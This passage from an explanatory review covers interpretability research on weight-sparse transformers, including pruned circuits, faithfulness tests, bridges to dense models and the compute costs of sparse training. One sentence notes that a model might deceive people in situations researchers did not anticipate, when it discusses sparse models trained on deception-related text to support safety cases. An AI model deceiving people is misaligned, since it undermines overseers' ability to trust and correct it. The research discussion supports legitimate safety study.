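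The bracket circuit is less tidy than the string one. The team removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate, which it warns can hide superposition. To check one of these edits, it replaced a later layer's contribution to the depth channel with a rescaled copy of the earlier layer's. This raised pretraining loss about a sixth as much as deleting the contribution did, so the redundancy is probably real but imperfect. The circuit's six channels also have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the team thinks it would be hard to trace the circuit without examples of the task. Someone trying to understand the whole model would not have a list of tasks to start from.

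The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its initial value, `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that token and copies the type to the position where the model uses it.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits fall short of the standard set by causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by swapping activations it treats as equivalent. The swaps left performance intact on only some tasks. In early experiments, they also found it much harder to get circuits that worked when the discarded nodes varied as they do on ordinary code than circuits that worked when those nodes were fixed at their average values (mean ablation). They argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make circuits look better than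 they are, because putting a model into unusual states should hurt its performance much more often than help it.

That is plausible for a randomly chosen set of nodes. But the pruning algorithm searches an enormous number of sets for one that scores well, so it may find the rare cases where the unusual state helps. Earlier researchers found that masks of this kind could make networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks, even though those networks contain no learned mechanism to discover.

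*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) tests whether this happens with Gao's method. Jacob Drori, who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, trained two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks. In one, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she". Most of the original result held up. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

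He then changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A sensible model of English would have no mechanism for this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference is mildly reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for a task the model never learned.

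Drori also compared circuits for the real tasks with the models they came from. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token, and the circuit works only because the surviving value channels are almost inactive except on names. Some nodes changed roles. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names after pruning. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full model.

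The most worrying result concerns prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. The two names always had opposite genders in the pruning data, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Drori ran pruning with 100 different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. He tested those circuits on prompts where both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the shortcut, but many of the circuits gave the right answer almost no probability. Reading one of those circuits would have given a researcher a clear and simple but false account of how the model chooses the pronoun.

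### How much of the original result survives

Drori's models had two layers where Gao's usually had eight, were less sparse than Gao's sparsest, and were trained on English stories instead of code. He switched nodes off by setting them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. He now thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, but it would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun. A commenter was surprised that zeroing gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite in similar experiments, but called the evidence about changed roles "very crisp". Drori adds that his 77 runs shared tuned settings and so were not fully independent.

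Drori also limits his verdict to the pruning algorithm and says his results reveal little about whether sparse training is promising. His verdict still casts doubt on the 16-fold figure, because the team measured it by pruning. The deletion test doesn't remove that doubt, since deleting the nodes that carry a name would ruin the pronoun task whether or not the rest of the circuit was faithful. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because the team used it to correctly predict new errors in the unpruned model, a kind of check that many of Drori's circuits failed.

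Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, may cause part of the problem. Pruning removes most of what the model writes there, so the final rescaling magnifies whatever is left, and a few weak nodes can look sufficient by themselves. When Drori held the scale at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This isn't a complete fix, because it made circuits generalise better in one model but worse in another.

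Other evidence suggests that there may be no single circuit to find. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), Sheng and Fu trained dense and weight-sparse models to predict steps in simple logical proofs. Circuits from a dense model and a 75% sparse one seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule chose the top ten. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random. The circuits still carried some information, because in the sparse models, ablating parts that appeared only in circuits for multi-rule proofs reduced accuracy on those proofs but had little effect on single-rule ones. Their sparsest model kept a tenth of its weights, so the results may not apply to models as sparse as Gao's.

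### Harder tests

Another commenter on Drori's post proposed a stricter test, which would switch off random subsets of the discarded nodes or let an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. A faithful circuit should pass either version. Pruning is a weaker test because it switches off all the discarded nodes at once, so their effects can cancel. If three nodes add 1, 3 and −3 to the score of the correct answer, switching off the last two leaves the total at 1, and the first node looks like the whole circuit. But switching off only the second lowers the total to −2.

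Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used both kinds of ablation in a different method, which splits a dense model's weights into simple components. They found the adversary important for identifying which components mattered, and they think this casts some doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks. Their own decomposition withstands a weak adversary but not a strong one. Its output diverged from the original model's by 0.8 on a standard measure after 20 steps of adversarial search and by 25 after 160 steps, compared with 67 when all the weight matrices were set to zero. A strong enough adversary can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise, so researchers have to limit it, and nobody has settled how robust a circuit should be. Drori proposes fixing the pruning algorithm next, then checking whether sparse models still have the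 smaller circuits.

Sparse training can also be tested without pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to predict where the weight matters, such as after verbs of speech. To test the program on new text, the researchers restored the weight only where the program predicted it would matter. The program passed if it picked out no more than half of all positions, restoring the weight there undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

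About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in Gao's model passed reliably, as did 10% in a sparse model of Drori's. Only 1.5% passed in a dense model with the same architecture and training data as Drori's, which is good evidence that sparse training itself makes individual weights easier to interpret. However, the test covers only when a weight matters, not what it does, and about 85% of the sampled weights in Gao's model did not pass it reliably.

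## Do sparse models tell us anything about dense frontier models?

If someone explained every remaining weight in one of Gao's sparse models, they would understand a small network that writes Python. The models people use are dense, and Gao's team doesn't expect sparse models to replace them.

### The cost of scattered zeros

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. This is because GPUs can't easily skip multiplications by zero, which make up most of the arithmetic in a sparse model.

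Most of a GPU's computing power comes from Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A block of 128 by 256 weights has 32,768 entries. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, scattered at random, the block holds about 33 nonzero weights, but the chip still fetches and multiplies all 32,768. The other cores perform about 16 times fewer operations per second, but they can skip the zeros, and the team found them more efficient once fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

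Training places further demands on compute and memory. Any weight set to zero may become nonzero again, so the optimiser still computes a dense update, covering every weight. AdamW also stores running averages for every weight, and training got worse when the team tried to discard most of them. Gradually changing a dense model into a sparse one would also take a lot of compute at scale.

The team thinks better software could make sparse models much more efficient, but they would still be less efficient than dense models, even on custom chips. A chip that sends each weight to its own destination needs space for wiring, and a dense chip can use that space for arithmetic. The team therefore rules out using its method to fully interpret a frontier model.

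More money might not be enough either, because the team has not kept circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, though a sparse model of equal ability might need fewer nonzero ones. Even if the method scales, the circuits for complex behaviours would be enormous, because the explanations go down to single weights. The team thinks people may need AI to understand them.

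### The case for studying them anyway

The team's main hope is that transformers learn the same circuit motifs (recurring patterns) whether they are sparse or dense, small or large. If so, researchers could learn what to look for in frontier models by building a series of interpretable "model organisms" (models made for study) up to the level of GPT-3, as in Gao's staged plan.

Induction heads are a good precedent for motifs that recur across scales. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model can predict C by using two kinds of attention head. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C carries a record that B came before it. The second, the induction head, uses that record to find C from the later B and copies it. Researchers found this circuit in a two-layer model. According to Barez and colleagues, the mechanism is more complex in larger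 models but the core principle is the same. However, the two-layer model was itself dense, so this precedent is not evidence that motifs found in sparse models also occur in dense ones.

The plan would also be expensive, since at the current overhead a sparse model at GPT-3's level would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to train as a dense one. OpenAI may be able to afford that, but it is a lot to spend on a model for study.

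Researchers could use fewer resources by trying to understand less of a model. The team suggests training a sparse counterpart to an existing dense model on a narrow set of texts, such as ones involving deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. The result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This is closer to pragmatic interpretability than to Gao's aim, and the team accepts that it might not allow ambitious reverse engineering. It would also depend on the choice of texts, because a model might deceive people in situations that the researchers had not thought to include.

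### Similar mistakes

The first piece of direct evidence is that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly. Their losses on individual tokens are about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models trained from different random seeds. Gao and colleagues fairly call this preliminary evidence that the two kinds of model behave somewhat similarly. But it is little evidence that they work the same way internally, because much of the difficulty depends on the text. Any competent model will predict the colon after `else` more easily than an arbitrary variable name, whatever mechanism it uses.

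The bracket circuit provides a more specific test. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in dense models of similar capability, so a prediction derived from the sparse model's circuit held for models the team had not analyzed. But a dense model could fail on long lists for some other reason. Finding a channel in the dense models that stores the same average would be much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than finding the same errors.

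### Bridges

The team can train a sparse model to follow a dense one, rather than hoping that two separately trained models will agree. It connects the models with bridges, placed before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge is a pair of learned maps. The encoder translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and the decoder translates back. A bridge works like an SAE, except that its latents are the residual channels of a working language model. The sparse model's weights therefore show how the latents at one layer lead to those at the next, which an SAE doesn't show.

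The dense model already exists. The sparse model and the bridges train together, with four goals:

- The sparse model should predict the next token well, as in ordinary training.
- Each encoder should predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and each decoder should do the reverse.
- When the dense model runs up to some point and the sparse model finishes from the translated activations, the final prediction should match the dense model's.
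- When the sparse model runs first and the dense model finishes, the prediction should match too.

A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to choose a sparse or dense version of each. The team would ideally train on all of them, but uses only those that switch between sparse and dense once. This training still ties the two models together far more tightly than matching outputs would, because the sparse model has to pass through translated versions of the same intermediate states. But the training does not determine how each block gets from one state to the next.

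The team tested bridges between sparse and dense four-layer models in two steering experiments. In each, they picked a node by hand from the sparse model's circuit and measured how the node's activation changed between two versions of a prompt. They then used the bridge to translate that change into a change in the dense model's activations, and added the result to them, scaled by a factor between 0 and 1.

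In the quote experiment, the team chose a channel that distinguishes double quotes from single ones. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote and pushed the channel towards its single-quote value. As intended, the model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

The other experiment had a weaker result. Python needs a colon after `while True` but a new line after `return True`. The team found a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. The team then pushed this channel towards its `while True` value on code ending in `return True`. The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was less steep. The team describes this as consistent with a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

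These results show that a bridge can translate a variable, at least in very small models, but not that the dense model computes the variable in the same way. Researchers can often find a direction that changes behaviour without using a sparse model, as Anthropic did with a single pair of prompts. A harder test would be to edit an intermediate step. If the dense model also finds the opening quote with something like the quote detector, suppressing the detector through the bridge should stop the model from finding the quote. The problem that Drori found with pruning also affects bridges, since the team uses pruning to find the circuit it interprets.

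OpenAI does not appear to have published a larger bridge since, or one trained on deception, or to have scaled sparse training further. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge, and cite only the original work.

### How different are sparse and dense models?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared Gao's sparse model with Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on varied text. They found that about 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in Gao's model were reliably interpretable, but only 0.4% of Pythia's weights passed the same test. Sparsity can't explain the whole gap, because the models also differ in size and Gao's was trained on Python, which is more regular than ordinary text. Drori's matched pair is a fairer comparison, and it showed a smaller gap.

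When the researchers scored each description on the same text it was based on, 12% of Pythia's weights passed, but nearly all of those passes were flukes. The sparse models also contained weights that had a large effect on their own, and about a quarter of these were reliably interpretable. The researchers found no such weights in their Pythia sample. A single weight in a dense model seems to do too little to have a function that anyone could describe.

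This supports sparse training but makes it harder to argue that its results transfer to dense models, because the better sparse models look by comparison, the less they resemble the models people want to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their method to frontier models, but only after someone finds better units than individual weights.

One way to reconcile the difference is the idea behind Gao's method, that a dense model approximates a much larger and less tangled sparse one. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tests what happens when part of a sparse model is compressed into a dense one. Its five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has sparse activations rather than sparse weights. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 can be active on any token, and most of the neurons appear to have a single meaning. The researchers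 trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy the outputs of one of these MLPs.

Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons that promote body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and time expressions after "upon". Each sparse neuron had 80% of its effect on about 20 dense neurons. The dense neurons' weights were roughly averages of the weights of the sparse neurons they combined, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled baseline.

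So compression can produce the kind of tangle that superposition predicts, and the tangle has structure. But the dense MLP was built to copy a sparse one. A frontier model learns from text, and nobody knows whether it approximates a tidy sparse network. Researchers would also have to work backward from the dense neurons to the sparse ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also used their sparse model to test two interpretability tools, an SAE and a transcoder. They trained both on one MLP and compared the results with its real neurons. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the nearest true ones, compared with 0.47 for the SAE's, even though the MLP's outputs are the kind of sparse sum that an SAE tries to recover. Sparse models can be useful in this way without sharing circuits with dense ones, because researchers can check a tool's results against known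 neurons. However, tools may rank differently on a frontier model than on a small story-writing model.

### Making a dense model's attention sparse

If sparse and dense models naturally share circuits, a sparse model made directly from a dense one should keep most of its circuits. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo to use fewer attention connections. They gave each attention head a gate for every pair of tokens. Each gate opens with a probability that depends on how well the query matches the key. They trained the models to minimise the number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near its original value.

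Only 0.22% of the connections in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo remained active, and the loss rose by no more than about 0.05. The circuits became much smaller. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task took 61 attention heads in the original model but 9 in the sparse one. The method also needs little compute compared with sparse pretraining, since each model took one or two weeks on a single GPU.

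But the new circuits only partly matched the old ones. On two tasks, about 40–50% of the most important heads in sparse GPT-2 were also among the most important in the original. For individual attention connections, the overlap was only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues don't see this as a failure, because they wanted to reorganise the computation into something simpler, but it is a problem for anyone hoping to explain the original model. Their sparse models started from the dense model's weights, whereas Gao's usually start from random ones, so there is even less reason to expect Gao's to end up with the same wiring as a dense model.

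The overlap figures count only heads and connections in the same place, so they would miss a motif that had moved. The heads that remained for the copying task were clear induction heads. This is some support for the idea of shared motifs, but it does not justify inferring a dense model's particular circuit from a related sparse model.

### Starting from the dense model

Two other methods look for sparse structure in the dense model itself, which at least partly avoids the question of transfer. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$. The numbers passed from $A$ to $B$ act as new units, each connected to a limited set of inputs and outputs.

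For example, four inputs and four outputs might be joined by 16 weights, all equal to 1. A single unit that adds up the inputs and sends the total to every output produces the same result with 8 connections. Real matrices don't simplify this neatly, so the method searches for the pair of sparse matrices that best reproduces the original matrix's outputs on a small sample of text. Researchers can then rank the units by their importance for a task and ablate the less important ones.

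The researchers applied this to one MLP matrix at a time, in GPT-2 and in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. At equal prediction loss, their circuits needed fewer connections than circuits made from transcoder latents, and fitting the matrices took less than 1% as much data as training the transcoders. In GPT-2, two exact factorisations with dense factors needed more connections than the sparse factors did, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix.

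But one matrix is a very small part of a 27-billion-parameter model. The largest model in which Yan and colleagues replaced all the attention and MLP matrices was GPT-2 Small. The errors accumulated, so the researchers had to fine-tune the nonzero values, which lowered the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. This roughly matched the 3.45 of a sparse-pretrained model, with under 1% of the training text. But only about 68% of the weights were set to zero, so the model was far denser than the ones in which Gao's team found its clearest circuits. The fine-tuned model is also not quite the one the researchers set out to explain.

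A model with fewer connections can still have units that people can't understand. Yan and colleagues looked at six important units in a circuit for comparing years, and only four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They also found that units feeding into an MLP's neurons interact through the nonlinearity, and warn against assuming that every unit is independent or has one meaning.

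Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) skip the decomposition in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that researchers gave up on ordinary neurons too early, partly because of how they had measured them. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used an MLP's output, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons. When Arora's team used the neurons' own activations in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

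A better way of ranking neurons, called RelP, closed the remaining gap with SAEs. It holds the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the current input and estimates each neuron's effect on the answer in a single backward pass. The test task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". When the researchers fixed all but about 200 neurons at their averages, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. When they fixed only those 200, the preference nearly vanished. In another task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. The researchers found small sets of neurons for individual steps and changed the answer by steering them.

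This weakens one argument for sparse pretraining, since small circuits evidently exist in dense models of a useful size and can be found without new training. The method also avoids the error terms that come with SAEs and transcoders. But the 200 neurons are not comparable with the 12 nodes of Gao's string circuit, because Arora and colleagues count only MLP neurons and leave the attention heads running, while Gao also counts every attention channel and every read and write to the residual stream.

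Finding a small circuit for one task also doesn't show what its neurons do in other tasks. Each of the 200 neurons may serve many of them, so researchers would need a new analysis for every behaviour they wanted to understand. Sparse pretraining is meant to produce neurons whose meaning stays the same across tasks, and the agreement experiment doesn't test for that.
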